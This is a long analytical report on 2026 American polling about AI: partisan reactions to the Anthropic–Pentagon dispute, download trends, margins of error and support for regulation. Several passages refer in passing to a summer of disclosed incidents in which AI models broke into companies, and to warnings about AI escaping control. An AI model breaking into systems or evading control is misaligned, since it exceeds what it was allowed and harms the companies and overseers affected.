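| Morning Consult, 25 February, all adults | Companies may ban uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 43% | – | 58% | – |
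| YouGov, 6–9 March, all adults | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use the tools any way it wants | 24% | 47% | 64% | 10% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March, registered voters | Anthropic, or Hegseth and the Department of War | 14% | 62% | 78% | 4% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Morning Consult's and Change Research's results, even though the Republican groups were fairly small. A survey by the AP-NORC Center (2026) that March included 377 Republicans among 1,150 adults, or about 33 per cent. With the same share, Change Research would have surveyed about 505 Republicans and Morning Consult about 648. Only 44 per cent of Morning Consult's respondents had heard more than "not much" about the dispute, so perhaps 285 of its Republicans were aware of it. For a result near 50 per cent, the simple formula gives these margins of error:

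Change Research: 1.96 × √(0.25/505) = 0.044, or ±4.4 points

Morning Consult: 1.96 × √(0.25/285) = 0.058, or ±5.8 points

The true margins are probably wider. AP-NORC published a margin of ±6.7 points for its 377 Republicans, a third more than the formula's ±5.0, presumably to allow for weighting. With the same allowance, Change Research's margin would be about ±5.8 points and Morning Consult's about ±7.7, so Morning Consult's 5-point lead for the Pentagon's side could easily be chance. The 18-point difference between the two polls in Republican support for that side is unlikely to be chance, since its margin is about ±9.5 points even with the allowance.

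### Did Republicans follow their leaders?

The timing of the polls fits an elite cue. When Morning Consult did its survey, Hegseth's ultimatum was a day old and Trump had not yet ordered agencies to drop Claude. By the time Change Research did its survey, both men had condemned the company and the formal designation had arrived. If Republicans took their position from Trump and Hegseth, that would explain roughly the change that the polls show.

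However, the polls' questions differed. Change Research named Hegseth in its question, so a Republican who had never heard of the dispute could have sided with him because of his party. It also described Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defence, and its summary of the choice did not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons. Morning Consult asked whether a penalty was justified, so a respondent could agree with Hegseth about the contract but think blacklisting Anthropic went too far.

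The polls also covered different groups. Registered voters tend to follow politics more closely than other adults, which may make them more partisan. Morning Consult's result included only people who knew of the dispute. It is hard to say how that affected the answers, because these people were more likely to have heard Hegseth's view but also more likely to know what Anthropic was refusing to do.

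YouGov's result suggests that naming Hegseth was not the only cause. Its answer options mentioned neither him nor Anthropic, yet Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24 per cent. In February, 43 per cent of Republicans had backed the company's side on a similar Morning Consult question. Support for the company's side was 19 points lower among Republicans in YouGov's poll and 6 points higher among Democrats, so the gap between the parties was 40 points instead of 15.

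Even this comparison is imperfect, because Morning Consult mentioned bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and many Republicans share Anthropic's concern about surveillance. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) describes an online poll of 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March, after Trump's order. Fifty-two per cent of Republicans said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. Demand Progress campaigns against such surveillance, and its press release gives no Republican figure for a similar question about military operations. Still, the result suggests that many Republicans opposed Anthropic even though they did not want the surveillance it had refused to allow.

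The change could also have explanations other than people following a leader. The United States began military strikes on Iran on 28 February, the day after the deadline, so both March polls took place during a war, when some people may have been less willing to see a company restrict the armed forces. Republicans and Democrats also held different views on military AI before Trump's order. In Morning Consult's poll, 35 per cent of Republicans supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, compared with 16 per cent of Democrats. Republicans also favoured using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, by 54 to 29, so the parties already disagreed on at least one part of the dispute.

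Cues from political leaders probably contributed to the Republican shift, but these polls cannot show how much. To test this, Change Research could have named Hegseth to a random half of its respondents and described the same position to the rest without naming him. It would have needed about 390 Republicans in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

News reports about such polls can easily leave out these details. ITIF announced that 50 per cent "of Americans" saw the penalty as overreach, but Morning Consult's memo gives that figure only for people aware of the dispute. The memo also lists 47 per cent, presumably for all adults. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", although its Republican respondents opposed the company by more than four to one.

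### Experiments on party cues

Experiments with real news have found smaller effects of party cues than the March polls might suggest. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested cues from 70 news articles on 12,177 people and found that most had modest effects. Earlier experiments often used invented statements with a clear party position and little else, whereas real articles usually contain more information about the policy and cues that are less obvious.

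*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) reports two large experiments in which learning about a policy made people rely less on party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. The effect of policy information could help explain why many Republicans agreed with Anthropic when a question mentioned surveillance but sided against it when asked to choose between the company and Hegseth.

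An experiment on the dispute run now would miss the effect that Trump's opposition to Anthropic has already had on Republicans who know about it. The best time to test that effect would have been before 27 February.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. Some first saw a short message claiming the chatbot was biased against their party. That message reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent compared with a neutral message, and participants who saw it argued back more.

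This result is relevant because Anthropic's opponents attacked its politics as well as its contract terms. Musk, for instance, wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization". Such attacks might make Republicans less willing to believe Claude or, perhaps, the company's warnings about AI. But the experiment measured how well a chatbot could correct economic mistakes, so it doesn't estimate their effect on trust in a developer.

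The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* found that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, than with those by Marc Andreessen, an AI investor. Each man said something different, so the result could reflect agreement with the message, trust in the speaker, or both.

### Downloads and reputation

Some consumers took Anthropic's side immediately. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February and passed ChatGPT in downloads across all phones the following Monday, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that O'Brien reported. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent that Saturday.

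The increases look smaller in absolute numbers. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites estimates from another firm, Similarweb, of 185,510 American downloads of Claude on 1 March, up 69 per cent in a day, and 312,210 of ChatGPT, up almost 4 per cent. Claude's total was fewer than one download for every thousand American adults. Some of Claude's growth came before the deadline, as it had risen from 131st place on Apple's chart on 30 January to the top 20 for most of February.

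Anger at OpenAI may have mattered as much as admiration for Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) reports that people removed the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the usual rate after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. Altman later admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Digiday cites a measure that rates how positive online discussion was from 0 to 100, on which Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 and OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's decline therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase in the gap between them.

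By May, Anthropic had a strong reputation among both Republicans and Democrats. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, it came 15th and OpenAI came 68th. Axios reported that Anthropic's scores from Republicans and Democrats were one point apart. OpenAI's gap had grown from one point in 2024 to 12 points, with Republicans more favourable.

The poll first included Anthropic in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so the company's earlier partisan gap is unknown, and the results cannot show whether the dispute hurt it among Republicans. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that the other AI firms had all "shifted to the right". The dispute might have kept Anthropic from showing the same Republican lean, by reducing its support among Republicans or raising it among Democrats.

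The small gap is still hard to reconcile with Change Research's 62 to 14. Republicans may dislike Anthropic's contract terms and still think well of its products. Or people answering a general question about reputation may not think about which politician is on which side. The people who rated Anthropic may also have been unusual, since nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of the company in Morning Consult's tracking that spring.

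News coverage can also exaggerate partisan gaps. The Washington Times wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but the figures it reported do not support this. A 12-point gap measures the difference between the parties, not how low either party's opinion is. And 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans.

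### A public relations victory?

Some critics thought Anthropic had lost the contract but won the argument through public relations. In the Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, George Landrith argued that mass surveillance was already illegal and that Pentagon policy ruled out weapons firing without human involvement, so Anthropic was demanding protections that already existed. He thought much of the coverage accepted the company's account too readily and helped turn a defeat into a "branding coup". Landrith had led a coalition that urged Hegseth to cancel the contract and treat Anthropic's behaviour as a supply chain risk.

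Landrith is right that Anthropic gained publicity and users, but this does not show that it refused the Pentagon's terms for that purpose. The company lost a large contract, risked its business with other military suppliers and could not have known how consumers would respond. In his legal argument, Landrith also fails to answer Amodei's point that the government can lawfully buy much of the data needed for mass surveillance. Anthropic's communication was not always skilful, however. An internal post written within hours of the designation leaked to the press, and Amodei apologised for its tone.

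Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agreed that models like Claude were too unreliable for weapons but said Anthropic had helped to cause the problem by exaggerating what they could do. "He caused this mess," she said of Amodei. She blamed the company's hype and the Pentagon equally, saying the Pentagon had fired the people who could have advised it better.

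Anthropic also loosened one of its safety commitments in the week of the dispute. According to Digiday, it dropped a firm pledge to pause training of more powerful models if it could not guarantee that they were safe. Digiday suggested that the public was responding to the visible dispute rather than the details of Anthropic's policies. Download figures don't measure what new users knew, but a public clash with the president was easier to notice than a revised policy document.

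Someone worried about existential risk may care more about the dropped pledge than the contract terms, because the pledge concerned whether Anthropic would build a dangerous model at all. The contract terms covered what one customer could do with existing models. People who trusted the company more because of the dispute may therefore have judged it on only part of its safety record that week.

### Trump's changing message

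Trump sent mixed signals about AI risk in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

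It is unclear whether these statements changed Republicans' views. Republicans who followed Trump closely would have had reason to worry less in September, accept some rules in early November and oppose strong ones two weeks later, so a poll at the end of the period might show no net change even if each statement had an effect. Quinnipiac and Pew both polled during this period, in late September and November respectively, but they asked different questions about trust, so comparing their results would not reveal a shift.

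To measure how each of Trump's statements affected Republicans' views, pollsters would need to have asked Republicans the same question before and after it. Democrats would be a poor comparison group, because some of them may move in the opposite direction when Trump takes a position. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning Republicans to see either his remark accepting guardrails or his remark opposing robust regulation. Because Trump made both remarks, any difference between the groups would come from their content.

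Evidence from before the autumn suggests that Trump's influence over Republican opinion on AI has limits. In May, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that having no regulation was best. They were also hearing from Republican leaders who disagreed with Trump. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws, and seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop an earlier version of the override.

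AI also has a shorter partisan history than most political issues. *How new issues become polarized* describes AI policy between 2017 and 2022 as an area where the parties could work together, though signs of division have appeared since. In a 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center still found relatively little polarisation on AI. Matt Levendusky, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked on the survey, said the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do".

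## Whether opinion moves when a safety story breaks

Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 led the evening news on three American networks. About three weeks later, 83 per cent of respondents were still unfamiliar with him and 65 per cent were unfamiliar with Altman, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). A safety story can only change the minds of people who come across it, so the size of its audience limits how far it can move a national poll.

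### How many people a story can reach

Alvarez, Clark and Halsey's *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of. The survey took place in mid-March, soon after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Only 1.8 per cent claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had invented, so not many people can have been ticking boxes carelessly. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults a similar question about AI products.

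| Company | Had heard of the company, March | Main AI product | Had heard of the product, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | Gemini | 83% |
| Meta | at least 92% | Meta AI / Llama | 67% |
| OpenAI | 74% | ChatGPT | 90% |
| Anthropic | 47% | Claude | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 42% | DeepSeek | 31% |
| xAI | 15% | Grok | 51% |

The two surveys covered different groups, so DeepSeek did not necessarily become less well known between March and June. Still, the gaps for OpenAI and xAI are large enough to matter to headline writers. Some ChatGPT users may not realise that a story about OpenAI is about the company that makes ChatGPT. Verasight probably raised Grok's figure by listing Elon Musk's name beside it.

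Awareness of Anthropic also varied by party and education. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of it, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than people with no education beyond high school. The researchers did not ask how respondents knew of a company, so the survey cannot show whether those who had heard of Anthropic learned of it from the news or by using Claude.

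Fewer people follow a particular dispute than recognise the company's name. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March, the week Anthropic sued, how closely they had been following news about AI programs used by the US government. Fifteen per cent said very closely, 38 per cent somewhat closely, and 41 per cent not very closely or not at all. In June, Verasight asked people whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to determine if a model was safe, and 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

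When Verasight asked who should have the final say in safety disputes between companies and the government, only 35 per cent were unsure, so some respondents must have had a view on the principle without knowing the case. A story about the case might do little to change those views, because they did not depend on it.

Far more people hear news about AI in general, mostly through social media, traditional news and science communicators. In early October, Navigator Research found that 83 per cent were hearing news about AI, and 34 per cent were hearing an equal mix of positive and negative stories. Negative stories reached 71 per cent of active news consumers and 60 per cent of passive ones, who come across news without seeking it out. But 59 per cent had heard little or nothing about an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", which Trump had signed weeks earlier at a summit with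 technology companies.

### What repeated polls found in 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 per cent expected more harm and 38 per cent more good. By March 2026 the figures were 55 and 34. In late September, after the summer's break-ins and the call for a slowdown, they were 53 and 34, which Quinnipiac described as "little changed".

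Quinnipiac's two 2026 polls had margins of error of ±3.3 and ±3.5 points, so the change between them has a margin of √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about ±4.8 points. The true change in the share expecting harm could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. This is good evidence against a large rise in pessimism over the summer, but not against a small one. The 11-point rise in the share expecting harm came earlier, before OpenAI disclosed the first break-in.

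Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also found that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, close to the 40 per cent of 2023. The increase was largest among people aged 18 to 29, whose share rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell most in this age group. The share with at least some trust fell from 30 to 20 per cent over the year, compared with a fall from 31 to 27 per cent among all adults.

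Gallup conducted its interviews from 4 to 11 May, during Musk's trial but more than two months before the break-ins became public (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*), so its result was not a reaction to the summer's news. Pew's latest survey, also in Roser, was conducted before the break-ins became public too. Between 22 and 28 June, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

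Navigator Research, a polling project that offers message guidance to progressives, asks people whether they have a favourable view of AI. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that net favourability fell from +8 in December 2025 to −9 in September. It rose to +1 in Navigator Research's poll of 1 to 5 October.

| Series | Positive and negative answers | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
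|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More good or more harm in daily life | 38–44 (April 2025); 34–55 (March 2026) | 34–53 (September 2026) |
| Navigator Research | Favourable or unfavourable view of AI | 49–41 (December 2025); 42–51 (September 2026) | 46–45 (October 2026) |

### Why the series disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Gallup and Quinnipiac both found views worsening between 2025 and the spring of 2026. Navigator measured its decline from a December reading, so some or all of it could have happened before Quinnipiac's March poll. In that case, both could be right about the following six months. The results published so far include no spring reading from Navigator that would settle this.

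The questions also measure different things. A person may have an unfavourable view of AI because of what it does to schools or artists, yet expect it to do more good than harm in their own daily life. The answer options matter too. Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as 37 per cent did in Pew's poll. In Gallup's poll, where people could answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, only 9 per cent chose "more good", compared with 34 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll, which has no such option. A middle option can also hide change, since someone who moves from mild optimism to mild pessimism may choose it both times.

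Comparing one pollster's result with another's can therefore suggest a trend that did not happen. In July, HarrisX found that 56 per cent of registered voters had a favourable view of AI and 36 per cent an unfavourable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). Comparing this with Navigator's September figures would suggest a fall of 29 points in two months.

Readers could make the opposite mistake in October and infer a sudden fall in opinion. Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, days after Navigator had found opinion almost evenly divided. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good. A 16-point fall in about a week is very unlikely. The two polls asked different questions, and Navigator covered registered voters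 rather than all adults.

Even a single pollster's results can mislead if the question changes. Quinnipiac found in March that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned about AI, and in September that 38 per cent were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The second question is about a much more extreme outcome, so the matching figures do not show that concern stayed the same.

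Biased sampling can seriously distort estimates of how many people hold an opinion. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 per cent with a randomly recruited panel. Trends are less affected, because a bias that stays the same from month to month cancels out when readings are compared. An opt-in poll could therefore be wrong about how many people dislike AI but right that the number is growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 18 to 21 September, may be an example. Its headline is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's result that month, which showed no change, although concern about AI's risks can rise while expectations for daily life stay the same.

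### Testing Navigator's ten-point change

The rise in Navigator's net favourability from −9 to +1 looks large, but net scores are less precise than the percentages behind them. To see why, give each respondent a score of 1 for a favourable view, −1 for an unfavourable view and 0 for neither. If a is the favourable share and b the unfavourable share, the average score is a − b, which is the net favourability. The average of the squared scores is a + b, because both 1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance of a single answer is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by the number of respondents gives the variance of the net score:

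(a + b − (a − b)²) / n

Navigator Research's *Authoritarianism Under Trump* (2026) describes each wave as approximately 1,000 interviews with registered voters over three to five days. With 1,000 in each wave, the calculation is:

September: (0.42 + 0.51 − 0.09²) / 1,000 = 0.000922

October: (0.46 + 0.45 − 0.01²) / 1,000 = 0.000910

Margin for the change: 1.96 × √(0.000922 + 0.000910) = 0.084, or ±8.4 points

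A change of 10 points is just outside this margin. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this large about 2 per cent of the time. However, the margin does not allow for weighting, which multiplies the variance by a number called the design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.68 for a survey about AI, and Quinnipiac's published margins imply a design effect between 1.5 and 1.6. Multiplying Navigator's margin by √1.68 gives ±10.9 points, so the change would no longer be statistically significant. The same is true for any design effect above about 1.42.

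Rounding could also have shifted each of the four percentages by up to half a point, so the true difference between the two samples could be anywhere from 8 to 12 points.

The 17-point fall from December to September is much harder to attribute to chance, because its margin of error is about ±10.8 points even with the larger design effect. But the net change from December to October was only −7 points, within the ±8.3 margin that applies before weighting. The simplest explanation may be that views of AI worsened moderately during 2026 and the September sample happened to be more hostile than the public. That would exaggerate the fall and then produce an apparent recovery. Navigator Research suggests instead that views "can be fast-moving".

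Changes within small groups are even less certain. Net favourability rose by 16 points among Republicans and by 22 among men aged 55 and over. If a third of the respondents were Republicans, the change among them has a margin of error of about ±15 points before weighting and ±19 after. The figure for older men is also one of many the pollster could have highlighted.

If the rise was real, its timing does not fit well with the idea that frightening news makes people dislike AI. Navigator published its September results five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, so at least some of those interviews probably took place before his call. All of the October interviews took place after it. People may have been reassured that the companies wanted to slow down. Republicans may also have followed Trump, who argued at his summit that AI companies should "self-regulate". A 16-point rise among Republicans,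 a third of the sample, would account for about half of the total change. But most people had heard little about the order Trump signed at the summit, and the poll did not test either explanation.

### Attention rose more clearly than opinion changed

The clearest change in Navigator's data is in the share of people who choose AI as one of the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that share was 7 per cent in December 2025, 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. The margin of error on the 10-point rise from August to October is about ±4 points after allowing for weighting, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

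The timing is consistent with agenda setting. Most of the rise came during the two months of break-in disclosures and the call for a slowdown, after a gain of only 4 points in the previous eight months. People still chose AI far less often than inflation and the cost of living, which 61 per cent chose, and about as often as crime and taxes.

But AI's importance was already growing before the summer. In March, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced for the climate campaign America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues but found it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. The break-ins may have sped up a trend that had other causes.

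These figures are relevant to a November 2025 paper by Trippenbach and colleagues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argued that prominent warnings about extinction had not increased public interest in regulating AI. Its examples from 2023 included an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a statement on extinction risk organised by the Center for AI Safety, and the international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Despite these events, online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

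The search data support the claim that the warnings did not send many people looking for information. They are weaker evidence about what people wanted, because someone can favour strict rules without searching for "AI regulation". Searches rose in August 2025 at the same time as the stories about suicide, but other events that month could have contributed to the increase.

The 2026 polls weaken the argument that the public will not pay attention to the most serious risks. Besides the rise in salience, Navigator Research found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60 per cent in December, a rise slightly larger than chance would easily explain. When respondents chose their two biggest concerns about AI, 44 per cent picked its impact on safety and security, the most common choice. Its impact on the economy and on society followed at 35 per cent each.

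However, that result does not refute Trippenbach and colleagues, because the safety category combined AI threatening humanity with cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons, so a person worried only about scams would have chosen it too. Even after a summer of stories about AI models breaking into companies, the Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

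The break-ins may even fit the paper's theory. Trippenbach and colleagues expected people to respond to harms that had already happened and were easy to imagine, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. By September 2026, warnings about AI escaping control came with examples involving real, named companies, whereas the warnings of 2023 had no examples. Researchers would need data from the weeks between the first break-in and the slowdown call to tell whether the examples or the warnings attracted more attention, but Navigator's readings are too far apart to separate the two well.

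### Jobs, electricity bills and personal use

Besides safety stories, growing fear for jobs gave Americans a reason to change their minds about AI in 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent.

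Gallup found a similar pattern, and its results by age suggest that job fears are a plausible explanation. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 13 points, from 62 to 75 per cent, in the same year that their overall view of AI worsened the most. But the share also rose 9 points among people aged 45 to 59, and people who come to dislike AI for any reason may then become more likely to expect job losses from it.

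The timing is not entirely clear either. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63 per cent of Americans expected fewer jobs, with no significant change since September 2025. That is consistent with Quinnipiac's 14-point rise if most of the rise happened in the spring and summer of 2025. In that case, growing fear for jobs would help explain why opinion soured by early 2026, but not any change later that year.

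Electricity bills are a more plausible cause of later changes. AI developers depend on data centres, which use a great deal of power. Boudreau reported that opposition to a local data centre rose from 32 per cent in December to 58 per cent in September, and that the share who thought data centres were bad for the country rose from 18 to 41 per cent. Both changes are much larger than the change in AI's own favourability. The most common worry, at 44 per cent, was that data centres would use too much energy and raise utility costs. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 72 per cent of opponents had given electricity costs as a reason.

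If anger about data centres is spreading to AI itself, opinion of AI should be worse where companies are building the centres. Boudreau suggests it is, but the evidence is mixed. Rural Americans, who see a lot of construction, viewed AI unfavourably by 55 to 37 per cent, while urban Americans were slightly favourable. The Midwest was also more negative than average. But in the South, one of the two regions where construction is most concentrated, opinion was the same as in the country as a whole, at 42 per cent favourable and 51 per cent unfavourable.

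Personal use probably pushed opinion the other way. Navigator Research found that the share of people using AI at least weekly rose by seven points between December and October, to 56 per cent. Frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI by 40 to 26 per cent, while people who rarely or never used it were more anxious than hopeful by 58 to 11. Part of this difference must come from who chooses to use AI. If use does make people more hopeful, its growth would have hidden some of the damage to opinion from safety stories, job fears or electricity bills.

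Pessimism about the economy may also affect opinion of AI. Navigator Research found that among people who were anxious about their own finances or the national economy, 49 per cent were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 23 per cent were more hopeful. Among people who felt confident about either, 29 per cent were more anxious and 44 per cent were more hopeful. A rise in prices could therefore make AI less popular even in a month without AI news.

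### Designs that could isolate one event

Job fears and electricity bills usually change over months, whereas a news story breaks in a day, so a sudden change in opinion just after a story is more likely to come from the story than from a slow trend. Pollsters can detect such a change if they measure opinion often enough, and three designs do this in different ways.

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people before and after an event. This removes the chance of drawing a more hostile sample the second time, which is the main doubt about Navigator's September result. It also reduces the margin of error for the change, which is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. With a correlation of 0.7, Navigator's margin of ±8.4 points would fall to about ±4.6 with no additional interviews.

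A panel would also let researchers compare people who had come across the story with people who had not, and check whether those whose electricity bills had risen changed their minds regardless of the news. The comparison would be imperfect because people who follow the news may also react differently to other events. Panel members also drop out, and repeated questions about AI can make those who remain pay more attention to it.

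Daily tracking surveys ask new respondents the same questions each day. Morning Consult already runs surveys of this kind on AI brands. Researchers can estimate the trend before an event, extend it, and see whether later answers depart from it. When the share giving an answer is near half, the change between two months has a margin of error of about ±5.2 points for a brand with 700 responses a month and ±2.0 points for one with 5,000, so the brands with the most responses would be suitable for such a study.

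Comparing a company in the news with one that was not would help rule out other causes of a change in trust, but few AI companies stayed out of the news in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed break-ins within about two months. For a short time in July, only OpenAI had done so. If trust in OpenAI had fallen then while trust in Anthropic and Google held steady, the disclosure would be a likely cause. Morning Consult's published yearly comparison ended in April, so it cannot show whether this happened.

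Researchers can also use a survey that is under way when a story breaks, because people who answered the day before and the day after should be similar except for the news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center came close to this by accident. It questioned 659 people between 17 February and 1 March and another 671 between 9 and 20 March. Trump's order to stop using Claude came on 27 February, near the end of the first period, and the Pentagon issued its formal designation between the two periods.

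Comparing the two groups would show whether opinion of AI changed around the time of the dispute, with a margin of about ±7 points for a share near one half. But the war with Iran also began on 28 February, and the comparison could not separate its effect from the dispute's. Inviting everybody at once creates another problem, because people who answer quickly tend to differ from people who need several reminders. Inviting a new random group each day avoids this.

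All three designs need enough respondents to detect a small effect. If a story reached 40 per cent of the public and lowered the favourable share among those people by 10 points, the national figure would fall by 4 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall with separate samples, a pollster would need about 2,400 people in each wave, or about 4,100 with Annenberg's design effect. Navigator polls often enough to catch a sudden change but interviews only about 1,000 people each time. Pew and Gallup each interviewed more than 3,000 people in 2026, but weeks before the first break-in became public.

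## What people want from regulation and how trust bears on it

Pollsters disagree about how many Americans dislike AI, but they agree that most want more regulation of it. They asked about regulation in different ways in four national polls from autumn 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC Center's poll, and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes one by the University of Southern California (USC).

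| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Navigator Research | About 1,000 registered voters, 1–5 October | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
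| Millman (USC) | 2,980 people, October | Whether the government does enough to regulate AI | 76% too little |

These majorities include people with little obvious reason to want new rules. Navigator Research found that 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation, as did 57 per cent of people who love AI. In the USC survey, 73 per cent of daily AI users thought the government was doing too little.

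The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in February and March, 65 per cent of adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. USC's figure in October was 11 points higher, but the surveys used different samples, so the difference is weak evidence of a rise. Navigator Research found a six-point rise by repeating its own question, which is better evidence.

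Most people already thought AI was moving too fast before the summer's break-ins. About six in ten registered voters said so in a Fox News poll in January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the figure at 63 per cent in February. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Fewer people called the pace about right or too slow than in AP-NORC's September poll, but nearly the same share called it too fast. The majority therefore probably doesn't consist of people who had no view and felt they had to give one.

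AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. People rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between conflicting aims.

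### How the alternatives change the answer

Few people object to a safeguard that seems to have no drawbacks. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 86 per cent of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed an opt-in sample of 1,007 people in June. Its question did not specify how the switch would work, so respondents could agree without considering who would control it or which services would stop when somebody used it.

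The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 per cent, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78 per cent, for mandatory safety standards over no regulation. Support exceeded opposition by a wide margin each time, so the general preference for oversight does not depend on one favourable wording. However, a heading in the institute's report, that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, does not match the report's own figures. These show that 61 per cent of Republicans backed government-led standards and 49 per cent backed coordinating standards with allies.

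Support for halting AI development varies much more. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. These shares total well over 100 per cent, so at least a third of people must have supported both, whereas other pollsters made people choose one option.

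| Survey | Proposed halt | Alternatives | Support for the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Pause advanced AI until companies prove it safe | People could also support slow development | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | Slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% |
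| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

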